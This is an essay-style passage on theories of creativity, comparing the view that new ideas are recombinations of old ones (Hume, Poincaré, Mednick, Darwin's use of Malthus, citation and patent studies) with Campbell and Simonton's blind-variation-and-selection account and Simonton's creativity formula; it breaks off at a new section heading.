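# Creativity and recombination: how a new explanation differs from a variant of an old one

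## What the question is and the words it needs

Creativity is the ability to produce ideas or things that are new and, on most definitions, valuable. Psychologists treat it as an ordinary capacity of the human mind, and philosophers ask what counts as creative. People in both fields have long disagreed about how anyone comes up with something new. A very popular answer is that new ideas are combinations of old ones. The advertising executive James Webb Young called an idea "a new combination of old elements", and Apple co-founder Steve Jobs said that "creativity is just connecting things". Farnam Street, a blog about thinking, quotes both men with approval.

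The popular answer is clearly right in part. People think with words, images and beliefs they picked up earlier, and without these they would have nothing to work on. In *The Deutsch Files III*, an interview with Naval (2024), the physicist David Deutsch rejects this answer but objects only to the word "just" in it. Both sides agree that new ideas use old ones, but they disagree about what else, if anything, goes into a new idea.

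Someone long ago put a bird's wings on a horse and got Pegasus, a stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023). People have enjoyed the result for well over two thousand years, but it doesn't explain anything about horses or birds. By contrast, a homeowner might combine two facts to explain a damp patch that keeps appearing on her bedroom ceiling. The patch appears on cold mornings, dries by noon and isn't affected by rain. She knows that a cold-water pipe runs above the ceiling and that a glass of iced water gets wet on the outside. She guesses that moisture from the morning shower rises into the loft, condenses on the cold pipe and drips. She already knew both facts, but combining them gives her an explanation of where the water comes from and why the patch comes and goes.

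The winged horse and the dripping pipe are both cases of recombination, which means forming an idea by putting existing ideas, or parts of them, together in a new arrangement. Most people feel that the two are different sorts of achievement. Recombination alone doesn't account for that difference, and it is harder to explain than it seems.

### New and valuable

Most psychologists use the standard definition of creativity, under which a creative thing must be both original and effective. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains originality (or novelty) as how uncommon, different or surprising a solution is, and effectiveness as whether it suits the task or people value it. It warns that both judgements change with time, culture and the person judging. Writers who want a reason for requiring effectiveness usually cite Immanuel Kant, who observed that there can be "original nonsense".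 A random string of letters, for example, may be new, but nobody would call it creative. Paul and Stokes suggest in *Attributing Creativity* that the definition is also popular because experimenters can easily measure both parts, by checking whether a subject solved the set problem and whether the subject had given that answer before.

Deutsch's own definition is narrower. Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2025) quotes the glossary entry from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which defines creativity as "The capacity to create new explanations". Taken strictly, this would exclude Pegasus, although elsewhere in his book Deutsch also counts works of art as creative.

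The philosophers Hills and Bird (2018) attack the standard definition most directly, in *Creativity Without Value*. One objection is that if original nonsense is not creative, then originality is not enough, but it does not follow that value is what was missing. They also argue from cases such as that of the astronomer William Herschel, who discovered Uranus and infrared radiation but also thought that the Moon was rather like the English countryside and that the Sun had a cool, inhabited surface. The same powerful imagination produced both sets of ideas, and Hills and Bird find it unrealistic to credit Herschel with one disposition for the good ones and another for the bad. On their view, a creative person has many new ideas, gets them by using the imagination, and is motivated to carry them through, whether or not the ideas have value.

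Defenders of the value condition have mostly settled for a weaker kind of value. The philosopher Berys Gaut requires only that a creative thing be good of its kind, so an ingenious instrument of torture can be creative without being good. Hills and Bird reply that someone could show creativity in thinking of a new version of the rack that kills its victims too quickly, though the device would be bad even for torture. Livingston, in *Explicating ‘creativity’*, proposes that creativity is originality in devising an effective means to some end, but the same example seems to count against this. Brainard, in *What is Creativity?*, finds the value in what the thinker learns. The inventor Nikola Tesla once planned a camera for photographing thoughts, on the false assumption that a mental image leaves a matching image on the retina. Brainard argues that Tesla still came to understand how mind-reading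 would be possible if the assumption were true.

That rescue makes value rather easy to achieve, since almost any coherent daydream teaches the dreamer what would follow if it were true. For explanations, at least, Hills and Bird have the stronger argument. Most explanations that people have proposed turned out to be false, and if only the true ones counted as creative, a thinker's creativity would depend on test results that might arrive centuries after the thinker's death. It is safer to judge a proposal's creativity separately from its truth.

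Other critics argue that the standard definition requires too little. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden holds that a creative idea must be surprising as well as new and valuable. Gaut and Kieran (2018), in *Philosophising About Creativity*, imagine a child who accidentally spills paint over a newspaper, leaving legible only a few words that happen to make a beautiful poem. The poem is new and valuable, but nobody would credit the child with creativity, and the obvious reason is how the poem came about.

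### Products, processes and persons

People call three things creative: a product (an idea or an object), the process that led to it, and the person who carried out that process. The standard definition is about products. As *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) points out, a judge needs only the output to assess originality, effectiveness, surprise or value. Brainard thinks a definition should not start with the product. Two canvases covered in attractive splashes and swirls could look exactly alike, yet one is a creative work because Jackson Pollock painted it and the other is a drop cloth that a muralist left on the floor to catch drips.

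Theorists agree much less about what the right kind of process is. Paul and Stokes list six proposals, among them that the process must not follow a recipe, that it must not copy, and that an agent must carry it out. They favour the agency condition, but grant that none of their arguments is conclusive by itself. Theorists often add such a condition to exclude things like sunsets, and *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) argues that generative AI is now challenging the intuitions behind it. *The process definition of creativity* drops the product from the definition and describes creativity as attention turned inward to mental representations and constrained by a goal that the thinker might not reach.

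*AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (2025) reports general agreement that an approach is not creative if it depends centrally on guessing, luck, a random process or mechanically checking every possibility. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because some psychologists hold that creative thinking has to be partly blind, and followers of the philosopher of science Karl Popper trace every new theory to a guess.

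Hills and Bird treat the creative person as basic, and creative acts and products as what such a person produces. Brainard objects with the example of Ted, a teenager who spends all his free time watching short videos. One day Ted thinks of an original joke, makes props, recruits a sibling, films and edits a funny video, and then goes back to only watching videos for good. Ted did one creative thing without being a creative person. Brainard concludes that the creativity of processes explains the creativity of persons and products. The case is persuasive unless one insists that Ted had a hidden creative streak.

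Whether recombination is creative depends on whether the question is about a product, a process or a person. For a product, it depends on the particular combination. Pegasus and a splice of two random sentences are both combinations, so a judge has to look at whether each is new and worth having. For a process, it depends on what accompanies the combining. Boden (2004), in *Creativity in a Nutshell*, contrasts creative combination with shaking marbles in a bag. She suspects that ideas seldom come together by chance, but even when they do, a thinker keeps the pair only after finding an intelligible link that gives it a point. A machine that printed every possible pair of nouns would print all the good pairs, but few people would call the printing creative. For a person, the question is about habit and motive, and someone who combines words all evening in a parlour game may have no creative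 disposition.

### New to whom

"New" is also ambiguous. In the seventeenth century, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each worked out calculus, the mathematics of continuous change. Whoever got there second is still considered creative, because he did not copy the other. Boden calls an idea P-creative (psychologically creative) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. She calls it H-creative (historically creative) if, as far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Every H-creative idea is also P-creative, since an idea that is new to humanity is new to the person who thinks of it.

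Boden's example is a girl of twelve who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote it first, but the girl's remark is still a work of imagination, unless an adult had been feeding her the parts. Gaut and Kieran mention a case in between, Gutenberg's printing press, which was new in Europe although Chinese monks had been printing from blocks for at least five hundred years.

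P-creativity is what mainly matters for understanding how minds produce ideas, as Boden says. Historical newness still has one practical use here, because an idea that nobody had before can't have been copied. But neither term measures how far a new idea departs from the old ones. A trivial change to a familiar theory can be H-creative merely because no one had made it before.

### Explanations, predictions and variants

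An explanation, as Deutsch and his readers use the word, accounts for what we observe by stating what is there, what it does, and how and why. The owner's story about moist air and a cold pipe is a small example. A prediction states only what someone will observe, such as that the patch will be back on the next cold morning. A lodger who had recorded when the patch appeared over three winters could make that prediction reliably without knowing there was a pipe.

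Variation means producing altered versions of an existing idea, by small changes or by recombination. The owner does this when she wonders whether the moisture comes from the tumble dryer instead of the shower. The result is a variant, an altered version of an explanation that keeps the original account of what happens and why. The source of the moisture has changed, but moist air still condenses on a cold pipe and the water drips.

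Suppose a plumber then suggests that the pipe has a hairline crack, which opens when the cold shrinks the metal. This is a different explanation, because the water now comes from inside the pipe and the shower has nothing to do with it. Yet it involves the same pipe, the same cold and the same drip. An explanation can be new even when it shares nearly all its parts with an older one, which is a first reason to doubt that a list of its parts can show whether it is new.

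### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about recombination often go wrong because people treat three questions as one: where an idea's ingredients come from, how a thinker produces the idea, and what makes it good. An example from Hills and Bird helps to separate them. The Britannia Bridge of 1850, over the Menai Strait in Wales, needed spans wide enough for ships to pass and strong enough to carry locomotives. Its engineer decided to make it from two rectangular wrought-iron tubes, and the longest wrought-iron span went from 10 metres to 140.

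The ingredients of the bridge were wrought iron, rectangles and tubes, all familiar by then. How the engineer hit on the arrangement is a matter for biography and psychology. He might have worked through every shape he could think of, or had the idea all at once, and the ingredients would be the same. How he found it also makes no difference to whether the idea was good, which depended on whether the tubes would hold up a train. Hills and Bird offer the bridge as a case in which we can recognise creativity without assessing value. But their description includes the fact that the tubes made the bridge strong enough, which is already a judgment that the idea worked.

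The slogan about connecting things answers the question about ingredients, but people often take it to answer the other two questions as well. Deutsch accepts much of it as an account of ingredients. In a passage that Brettworks quotes, he writes: "We create theories by rearranging, combining, altering and adding to existing ideas", and he adds that we do so intending to improve on them. One can therefore agree with Young and Jobs about where ideas get their parts and disagree with them about everything else. People can just as easily make the opposite mistake of admiring a theory and inferring that its parts must have been new.

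Theorists have four main accounts of creativity, which do not all emphasize the same question. On the recombination account, every new idea is a new arrangement of old ideas or parts of them. On the account of variation with selection, thinkers produce candidate ideas without knowing which will succeed, keep those that pass some test, and build on them. On the account that Boden popularized, people can be creative by combining ideas or exploring an existing style, but the deepest creativity lies in changing the rules that determine which ideas a person can form. On the account that Deutsch takes from Popper, a thinker starts with a problem, guesses at an explanation that would solve it, and then looks for errors in the guess.

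## The case that every new idea is a recombination of old ones

The recombination account is much older than the remarks of Young and Jobs. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), applied it to everything that anyone can think. He holds that the mind can only compound, transpose, augment or diminish the materials it gets from experience, even though the imagination looks unlimited and can picture a monster as easily as a cow. We think of a golden mountain by joining gold to a mountain, and of a virtuous horse by joining virtue, which we know from our own feelings, to the shape of a horse. Hume thinks that people get even the idea of God this way, by taking the wisdom and goodness they find in their own minds and increasing them without limit.

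Hume argues first that any idea, however lofty, can be analysed into simple ideas copied from earlier sensations or feelings, and he challenges anyone who disagrees to produce a counterexample. His second argument is that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it. A blind man, for example, has no notion of colour.

Hume then gives a counterexample himself. A man has seen every shade of blue except one. When he sees the other shades arranged from darkest to lightest, he notices a gap. Hume thinks the man could picture the missing shade, and since Hume also thinks that each shade is a separate simple idea, the man wouldn't have assembled it from parts. Hume calls the case too unusual to matter. A defender might say that the man darkens a neighbouring shade, which would be augmenting. That seems fair, but augmenting and diminishing change an idea without joining it to another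 one, so Hume's list already includes more than combination.

Hume was also explaining where concepts come from, but an account of discovery needs more than that. The idea of a golden mountain is neither true nor false, while an explanation has to be one or the other. Later in the same book, Hume argues that nobody can discover causes by inspecting ideas. Even with perfect powers of reason, Adam could not have worked out from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would drown him, and would have had to learn it from experience. The four operations might therefore give the owner of the damp ceiling the idea of a dripping pipe, but they would not give her grounds for believing it.

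### Combining and choosing

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described how he combined ideas in his own work. He had spent two weeks trying to prove that functions of a certain kind could not exist. Every day he worked for an hour or two, tried a great many combinations and got nowhere. One evening he drank black coffee, couldn't sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had shown that a class of these functions did exist. Some time later, on a geological excursion, he was stepping onto an omnibus when he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He checked the result when he got home.

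Poincaré, whom defenders of the recombination account like to quote, considered combining the easy part. He wrote that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but nearly all of them would be of no interest. In his view, the mathematician's talent lies in making the few useful ones and avoiding the rest, and the useless ones mostly never come to mind. He guessed that conscious work sets certain ideas moving, that these collide outside awareness, and that only the most harmonious results appeal to the mathematician's sense of beauty strongly enough to become conscious. He admitted that this was a hypothesis, and that an idea that satisfies the sense of beauty sometimes turns out to be false.

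Before he boarded the omnibus, Poincaré already knew both the transformations and the geometry, but not that they were the same. His discovery can be called a combination of the two, but it was also a claim that they were identical. That claim might have been wrong, and he could have thought about both together for years without making it.

In *The Act of Creation* (1964), Arthur Koestler coined the word "bisociation" for seeing one thing in two frames of reference that people usually keep apart. One of his examples is Archimedes, who had to find out whether a crown was pure gold. He needed its volume but couldn't measure such an irregular shape without melting it down. He also knew, like everyone else, that the water rises when you get into a bath. He connected these facts from different parts of his life when he noticed that the rise in the water measures the volume of whatever goes in.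 Koestler thought that bisociation also produces jokes and works of art. The theory therefore covers a lot, but it leaves open why some bisociations produce jokes while others produce discoveries like Archimedes' method.

The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick turned the idea into a test. In 1962 he defined creative thinking as combining associated elements in new ways that are useful or meet a set requirement, and he considered the result more creative when the elements were more remote from one another. On his theory, people who can think only of "chair" when they hear "table" are at a disadvantage to people who have many weaker associations. Mednick's Remote Associates Test gives three words, such as "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". Psychologists still use the test widely because it is quick and each item has one correct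 answer. However, someone who answers "cheese" learns nothing new about cheese, because they have only found three links that most English speakers already have.

The philosopher David Novitz stated the most sweeping version of the view in *Creativity and constraint* (1999). He was replying to Boden, who thinks the most radical creativity changes the rules by which people form ideas. Novitz objected that her account leaves out some clear cases of creativity and proposed that creativity is simply the recombination of old ideas. Nanay, in *An experiential account of creativity*, thinks each account is right about some cases but neither covers them all.

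The story of Charles Goodyear shows one difficulty for Novitz. Goodyear is said to have dropped one substance after another into liquid rubber, including cream cheese, until he tried sulphur and discovered vulcanization. Rubber with sulphur was a new and very valuable combination, yet Novitz, like most theorists, does not count the discovery as creative. Nanay thinks we know too little to judge, because Goodyear was proceeding mechanically if he lined up everything in his laboratory and worked along the row, but was being creative if he had run out of candidates and then thought of sulphur, which he had never considered. The combination is the same either way, so a theorist who thinks the difference matters must be relying on something else.

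The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has developed the combinatorial view furthest for science. In *Scientific Creativity*, he holds that creativity, discovery and invention all require some combinatorial process, and he cites Poincaré, Mednick and Albert Einstein's remark about "combinatory play" to show that the thesis is old. His examples include Isaac Newton, who joined Galileo's mechanics to Johannes Kepler's astronomy to explain the solar system, and Thomas Edison, who combined his work on the telegraph and the microphone and arrived at a way of recording sound. Simonton does not think combining is enough, since most combinations are not creative. A thinker also does not know beforehand how useful a new combination will be, so somebody has to evaluate it afterwards. His formula for a solution's creativity multiplies its originality, usefulness and surprise.

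### What Darwin got from Malthus

Another of Simonton's examples is Charles Darwin, who realised that the kind of population growth Thomas Malthus had described would cause a struggle for existence, and that this struggle would drive evolution. Darwin is probably the best single case for the recombination account, because historians know a good deal about what he had read and when.

By the autumn of 1838 Darwin had been convinced for more than a year that species change, but he had no satisfactory account of how. He knew from animal breeders that individuals differ, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that choosing which animals reproduce can greatly alter a breed. The geologist Charles Lyell had taught him that the Earth is very old and that slow causes can have large effects. On his voyage in the *Beagle* he had seen that the animals of an island tend to resemble those of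 the nearest mainland. Then he read Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*. Malthus argued that an unchecked human population would double about every twenty-five years, that the food supply could not keep up, and that hunger, disease and other checks therefore hold the numbers down. He used this argument against writers who expected society to become perfect.

Darwin's theory was that every species produces more young than can survive. The young differ slightly, and some differences help those that have them to survive and breed. Offspring inherit these differences, which accumulate over a very long time until the descendants are a new species, well suited to its way of life although nobody designed it.

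Malthus, breeders and Lyell all clearly influenced Darwin's theory, but Darwin also made claims that he could not have found in any of them. Malthus used the struggle for food to explain why there are not more people, while Darwin used it to explain why living things have the features they do. Darwin proposed that selection, which breeders carry out with a purpose in mind, could also happen without a selector. He took the long timescale from Lyell but had to reject Lyell's view, argued at length, that species vary only within fixed limits.

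Malthus is an especially difficult case for the recombination account because he wrote about both population pressure and selective breeding in the same book, forty years before Darwin put them together, but used breeding to argue for the opposite conclusion. In the first edition, published in 1798, he discussed the Leicestershire sheep, which breeders were selecting for small heads and small legs. He argued that they obviously could not go on until the heads and legs had disappeared, so there must be a limit to how far an animal can change.

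Hume's terms can describe what Darwin did. He removed the breeder (diminishing), put death by hunger in the breeder's place (transposing), and extended the result to every living thing (augmenting). This description is accurate, but it helps only a reader who already knows Darwin's theory, because the same operations on the same materials would also give a theory in which overcrowded sheep select their breeders.

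Defenders can point out that Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently in 1858, and that he too had Malthus in mind. Two naturalists with similar ingredients reached the same theory, which is good evidence that the ingredients mattered. But many other people had read Malthus and knew something about livestock without arriving at natural selection.

Defenders also have a logical argument, which I find harder to answer than the one from Wallace.

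Several statements can together imply something that none of them implies alone. Suppose that animals produce more young than can survive, that the young differ in ways that affect which survive, and that their offspring inherit these differences. It follows, without any further assumption, that the helpful differences will become more common.

The argument works for that step, but Darwin did not get all of the premises from his reading. He had to suppose that small inherited differences regularly decide which wild animals live. Neither Malthus nor the breeders had claimed this, and a sceptic could reasonably have thought that frost and famine kill regardless of such differences. The premises also don't imply that this process produced the species around us. That was a further guess, and Darwin spent the next twenty years collecting evidence for it and worrying about objections.

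### Counting combinations in papers and patents

A single case can't show how often successful work depends on unusual combinations, so some researchers have turned to large databases. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined 17.9 million research articles from the Web of Science, an index of journal papers and their references. They recorded which two journals each pair of references in a paper's bibliography came from. The 15,613 journals can form about 122 million pairs.

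To find out which pairs of journals were unusual, they counted how often papers cited each pair together in a given year. They then shuffled the citation links between papers at random, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper and their spread over time the same, and counted again. The comparison gave each pair a z-score, which measures how far the real count lies above or below the count expected by chance. In 1980, for example, papers cited the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* together with *Experientia* much more often than expected (a z-score of 21.55), and with *Life Sciences* much less often (−17.67).

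Each paper therefore has a range of scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional most of a paper's pairings were, and the score at the tenth percentile to check whether some were unusual. Most science was very conventional. Half of the papers from the 1990s had a median above 99.5, and only 2.67 per cent had a median below zero. About 41 per cent had a score below zero at the tenth percentile.

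They then asked which papers became hits, meaning that they were in the top 5 per cent by citations eight years after publication. These are the numbers of hits per 100 papers published from 1990 to 2000:

| | With some unusual pairings | Without unusual pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Median conventionality in the upper half | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Median conventionality in the lower half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The most successful papers placed a few unusual combinations among very familiar ones. Uzzi and colleagues found similar results in other decades and across 243 fields. They compare this mix to Newton's use of accepted geometry, rather than his own calculus, to present gravitation, and to Darwin's decision to begin *On the Origin of Species* with well-known facts about breeding. Only 6.7 per cent of papers had this mix, and more than 90 per cent of those still weren't hits.

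These results support the recombination account, but they count against a simple reading of Mednick. If remote ingredients were enough to make work influential, papers with unusual pairings and a less conventional base should have done very well, but they did only slightly better than average. The results fit better with Poincaré's view that the most fertile combinations often join distant fields, but that most combinations of distant things are sterile.

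Uzzi and colleagues also found that teams of three or more were 37.7 per cent more likely than single authors to include unusual pairings. One would expect this if team members bring different knowledge. But larger teams tended to get more citations than smaller ones with the same mix of pairings, so the mix cannot fully explain their success.

Later studies partly support the method and partly complicate it. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked for papers from 2001 that cited pairs of journals no earlier paper had cited together. The most novel papers were more likely to end up in the top 1 per cent by citations, but their success varied more and took longer, so a count that stops after a few years may miss some of them. Bornmann and colleagues (2019) compared two such measures with expert reviewers' labels for biomedical papers. A score based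 on the method of Uzzi and colleagues mostly matched the experts' labels, while the one based on first-time pairs often did not. Two reasonable ways of counting new combinations can therefore give different answers about which papers are new.

For inventions, the main study is *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), in which Youn, Strumsky and colleagues analysed United States patents from 1790 to 2010. The Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies involved, and the researchers treated these codes as the elements being combined. Inventors produced new combinations and refined existing ones in steady proportions throughout the period, while new codes came to appear much more slowly. Measured this way, recent invention overwhelmingly combines existing technologies. But each code stands for a technology that was once new, and counting combinations doesn't explain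 where those technologies came from.

Data on papers and patents can show which combinations are common and which do well, but they can't show that an idea was anything other than a combination, because the method counts nearly every paper or patent as one. If each paper is represented as a set of journal pairs, every paper with at least two references is a combination. Much the same is true of patents represented as sets of codes.

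The elements are also very coarse. Two scientists who cite the same two journals get the same score, even if one is borrowing a method and the other is arguing that both journals have published nonsense. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, so it would have no score. Citations also measure attention, and a paper that draws on two fields may get more of it simply because it has two sets of potential readers. The findings still have value, but they concern influence and the sources that scientists cite, not whether a paper contains a new explanation.

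### How small are the pieces?

According to the triviality objection, the claim that every new idea recombines old ones is uninformative if the elements are small enough. *On the Origin of Species* and a railway timetable are both arrangements of letters and numerals, as is every book that anyone will ever write in English. Most Western tunes are likewise arrangements of twelve notes. Nobody can think of a counterexample to the recombination account when the elements are this small, but the account then applies equally to a great theory, a dull one and a page of gibberish.

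The claim that every new idea is a recombination of old ones becomes interesting when the elements are whole ideas. For example, "Darwin's theory is Malthus plus animal breeding" is informative about the theory and could be false. Taken strictly, it is false, because Darwin contradicted some of what his sources believed and added suppositions of his own.

People move between the two versions without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system as an example of combination, with electrons orbiting a nucleus as planets orbit the Sun. A critic may object that planets can orbit at any distance, while Bohr's electrons can occupy only certain orbits. The defender replies that Bohr got this from another old idea, Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in fixed amounts. The critic then points out that in Bohr's atom the frequency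 of the light depends on the jump between two orbits and need not match the frequency of the electron's motion, which contradicted the physics of the time. The defender can find old ideas in that too, such as "frequency", "difference" and "jump". But the elements being combined are now single words rather than theories, and the defender can answer any further objection the same way.

Simonton's version runs a similar risk because it may count too many mental processes as combining. His list of processes that can generate combinations includes analogy, play, dreams, dissecting a problem, reversal and reframing. If reversing an assumption counts as combining, it is hard to think of a mental process that wouldn't.

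Defenders' best reply is to specify the elements and operations in advance. Hume came close to doing this, which is why his missing shade of blue is a real difficulty for him. Boden's conceptual spaces work the same way, because each consists of basic elements and rules for forming ideas from them. In chess, for example, the elements are the pieces and the rules are the legal moves. Once someone has specified the elements and rules, there is a definite answer to whether a given idea lies within the space, and sometimes it does not. Defenders who accept this have a testable theory, but they can no longer assume that *every* new idea is a recombination and must show it for each set of elements and rules.

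The recombination view also implies that people who lack one of an idea's ingredients should tend to miss the idea. Simonton suggests that Galileo recognised mountains on the Moon because his artistic training had taught him how light and shade represent solid shapes. By contrast, the English astronomer Thomas Harriot drew the Moon through a telescope in the summer of 1609, some months before Galileo did, and his sketch shows a rough edge between light and dark but no mountains. After Galileo published his account, Harriot's drawings began to show craters.

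The comparison gives some support to the view that a missing ingredient can prevent someone from having an idea, though two men are a very small sample and Galileo also had a better telescope. It gives much less support to the view that having the ingredients is enough to produce the idea, since many Italian painters understood light and shade, and any of them could have wondered whether the spots on the Moon were shadows.

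## The case that creativity is trial variation followed by selection

Poincaré and Simonton both thought that most combinations are worthless and that somebody has to sort them. In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell built a theory of creative thought around this sorting, which he extended to every process by which living things gain knowledge. Psychologists call the theory blind variation (producing candidates without knowing which will succeed) and selective retention (keeping those that pass a test). Campbell repeated its core in his last paper, which *Evolution and Cognition* published in 1997, after his death.

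### Campbell's three conditions

The theory requires a source of variation, a consistent process of selection, and a way to preserve and reproduce what is selected. A baker who knows no chemistry can improve his bread if he has all three. He changes the flour, the water or the baking time from one batch to the next, his customers buy some loaves and leave others, and he writes down the recipes that sold. Without the changes, he would always bake the same loaf. If his customers wanted something different every day, he could learn nothing from the sales, and if he kept no notes, he would soon lose each good recipe.

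In biological evolution, mutation introduces variation, the environment selects among the variants, and reproduction preserves those selected. Campbell saw the same pattern in trial-and-error learning and in science. He asked how knowledge could have grown from that of a virus-like ancestor to that of a modern physicist. If every advance had been made with foresight, he argued, it would only have used knowledge that somebody already had. A real gain must therefore come from a step beyond what anyone could foresee, and in that sense the step is blind. The steps that succeeded began as blindly as those that failed, and the conditions they met in the world determined which succeeded.

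The argument proves less than Campbell wanted, because people can go beyond what they know while still knowing a good deal about where to look. For example, a detective who has narrowed a murder down to two suspects doesn't know which of them did it, but her guess has a good chance of being right.

Campbell had many forerunners. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain argued in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*, that inventors depend so heavily on chance that their best hope is to make more experiments. *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (Simonton, 2022) reports that Darwin bought Bain's book on a family friend's recommendation but never read it. Cziko's *Without Miracles* quotes the psychologist William James, who thought triumphant hypotheses and absurd ones are "on an exact equality in respect of their origin". It also quotes the economist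 Stanley Jevons, who thought great discoverers probably make more errors than lesser ones.

### Blind but not random

In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton quotes the two marks of blindness that Campbell gave in 1960. The trials do not depend on the conditions in which they occur, and a correct trial is no more likely to come at one point in the series than at another. A thief who tries a three-digit lock in order from 000 to 999 meets both conditions, because nothing about the lock affects the order of his attempts and 417 is no more likely to open it than 418. His search is blind even though it is not random and anyone watching could predict his next attempt.

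Simonton admits that for years he confused the matter by calling the theory "Darwinian" and equating blind variations with random ones, though Campbell had done neither. He now holds that all random variations are blind but that a planned, systematic search can be blind too.

He also holds that blindness comes in degrees. When James Watson was working out the structure of DNA, he had to find how its four bases fitted together inside the double helix. He knew that one of four possible arrangements had to work, so each had about a one-in-four chance. Watson could have searched less blindly by using the biochemist Erwin Chargaff's finding that certain bases occur in equal amounts.

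### Shortcuts that stand in for trials

Anyone who traces all knowledge to blind trials has to explain why people can cross a room without bumping into every piece of furniture. Campbell's answer is that people and animals retain the results of earlier selections. Principia Cybernetica Web describes a vicarious selector as retained knowledge that rules out a candidate before the environment does. Sight, for example, lets a person detect a wall without walking into it, and a cane lets a blind person do the same.

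Thinking can work the same way. The owner of the damp ceiling wonders whether the roof leaks, remembers that rain makes no difference to the patch, and drops the idea without checking the roof. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls creatures that can do this "Popperian", because they can reject a bad hypothesis instead of dying by acting on it.

Campbell argued that each of these shortcuts is itself a product of earlier blind variation and selection. Natural selection produced eyes, and people learned by experience that leaks follow rain. He also argued that using a shortcut still involves trials, though they take less effort. The owner still has to try out the roof, the pipe and the tumble dryer in her head. Because shortcuts can also vary and be selected, Campbell pictured them as a nested hierarchy, with the life and death of organisms at the bottom.

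*The Organization of Knowledge (2022)* objects that Campbell does not explain how a shortcut can substitute for what it replaces. This matters in the roof example because the owner's memory of dry patches on wet days counts against a leak only if she understands how roofs leak. She therefore needs another explanation to eliminate the bad one.

Campbell warned that selection does not guarantee truth. Sharks and killer whales have similar shapes partly because both have to move through water, but their ancestry and way of hunting also affected their shapes. Similarly, he thought that which scientific beliefs survive depends only partly on the facts. It also depends on what journals publish, what teachers pass on and what holds a group of researchers together. He noticed that the pattern of variation, selection and reproduction fitted his relatives' Appalachian churches just as well as science.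 A consistent selection process therefore improves explanations only if it favours good ones.

### Simonton's formula

Campbell never defined creativity, and he described blindness only loosely. Simonton tried to make both exact by giving each idea three numbers between 0 and 1, which apply to one person at one time:

- *p* is the initial probability that the person will come up with the idea.
- *u* is how useful the idea proves to be.
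- *v* is how much the person already knew about its usefulness when the idea occurred.

The idea's creativity is then

c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

where (1 − p) measures originality and (1 − v) measures surprise. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. Simonton's examples are a reinvented wheel, which isn't original, a bank safe made of soap bubbles, which isn't useful, and a straightforward adaptation of an earlier patent, which isn't surprising.

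He also discusses an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Two strings hang from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and the subject has to tie them together using objects in the room. An obvious solution is to lengthen one string with an extension cord. Most subjects needed a hint before they thought of a much less obvious one, which is to tie pliers to one string, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. The values below and the third idea are invented to show how the formula works.

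| Idea | p | u | v | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen a string with an extension cord | 0.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Use the pliers as a pendulum | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.86 |
| Blow on a string until it swings across | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.95 × 0 × 0.9 = 0 |

The cord and the pliers solve the problem equally well, so their scores differ only because of originality and surprise. Blowing is as original as the pendulum but scores zero because it doesn't work. High scores are hard to reach. In Simonton's example, an idea with p = 0.1, u = 0.9 and v = 0.5 scores only about 0.41, although it is very original and almost perfectly useful. A person who remembers solving the problem before would score zero for repeating the solution.

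Simonton calls p × u × v an idea's "sightedness". The extension cord scores 0.72 and the pendulum 0.005. Raising p or v increases sightedness and lowers creativity, so a highly sighted idea can never be highly creative. In the earlier paper he defined blindness as 1 minus sightedness. Oddly, this meant that an idea everyone knows to be useless counted as completely blind, because u is zero. By 2022 he was defining blindness as 1 − v, which removes the oddity.

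Simonton's conclusion that creativity requires blind variation follows from his definition of creativity, which already includes not knowing in advance whether an idea will be useful. He raises this worry himself and replies that the theory also makes predictions about behaviour. Creative people should produce many useless ideas for each useful one, their ideas should not improve steadily from one trial to the next, and they should sometimes return to an idea they had put aside. He finds the first and third of these patterns in Pablo Picasso's sketches for the painting *Guernica*. He says the theory would be false as a general account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try. Checking this would be a real test, but it needs a large, representative sample of well-documented cases, which Simonton was still calling for in 2022.

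The formula also produces some strange results. The score is highest when an extremely useful idea comes to someone who was unlikely to think of it and had no inkling that it would work. Charles Goodyear would score close to the maximum if he tried everything on his shelf in turn and happened to reach sulphur, yet most theorists deny that he was creative in that version of the story. By contrast, when the owner of the damp ceiling thinks of condensation, she can see at once that it would explain the cold mornings and why rain makes no difference. This raises v, which lowers her score. For explanations that seems backwards, because having a reason to think a guess would solve the problem is part of what makes it a good guess.

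The formula also doesn't help anyone judge usefulness. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. Simonton's slides *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015) present two responses: George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's hypothesis that moving bodies contract, and Einstein's special relativity. Both fit the result. Someone who thinks Einstein's theory was more useful can give it a higher u, but the formula doesn't provide a reason for doing so.

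### Sutton on machines that only imitate

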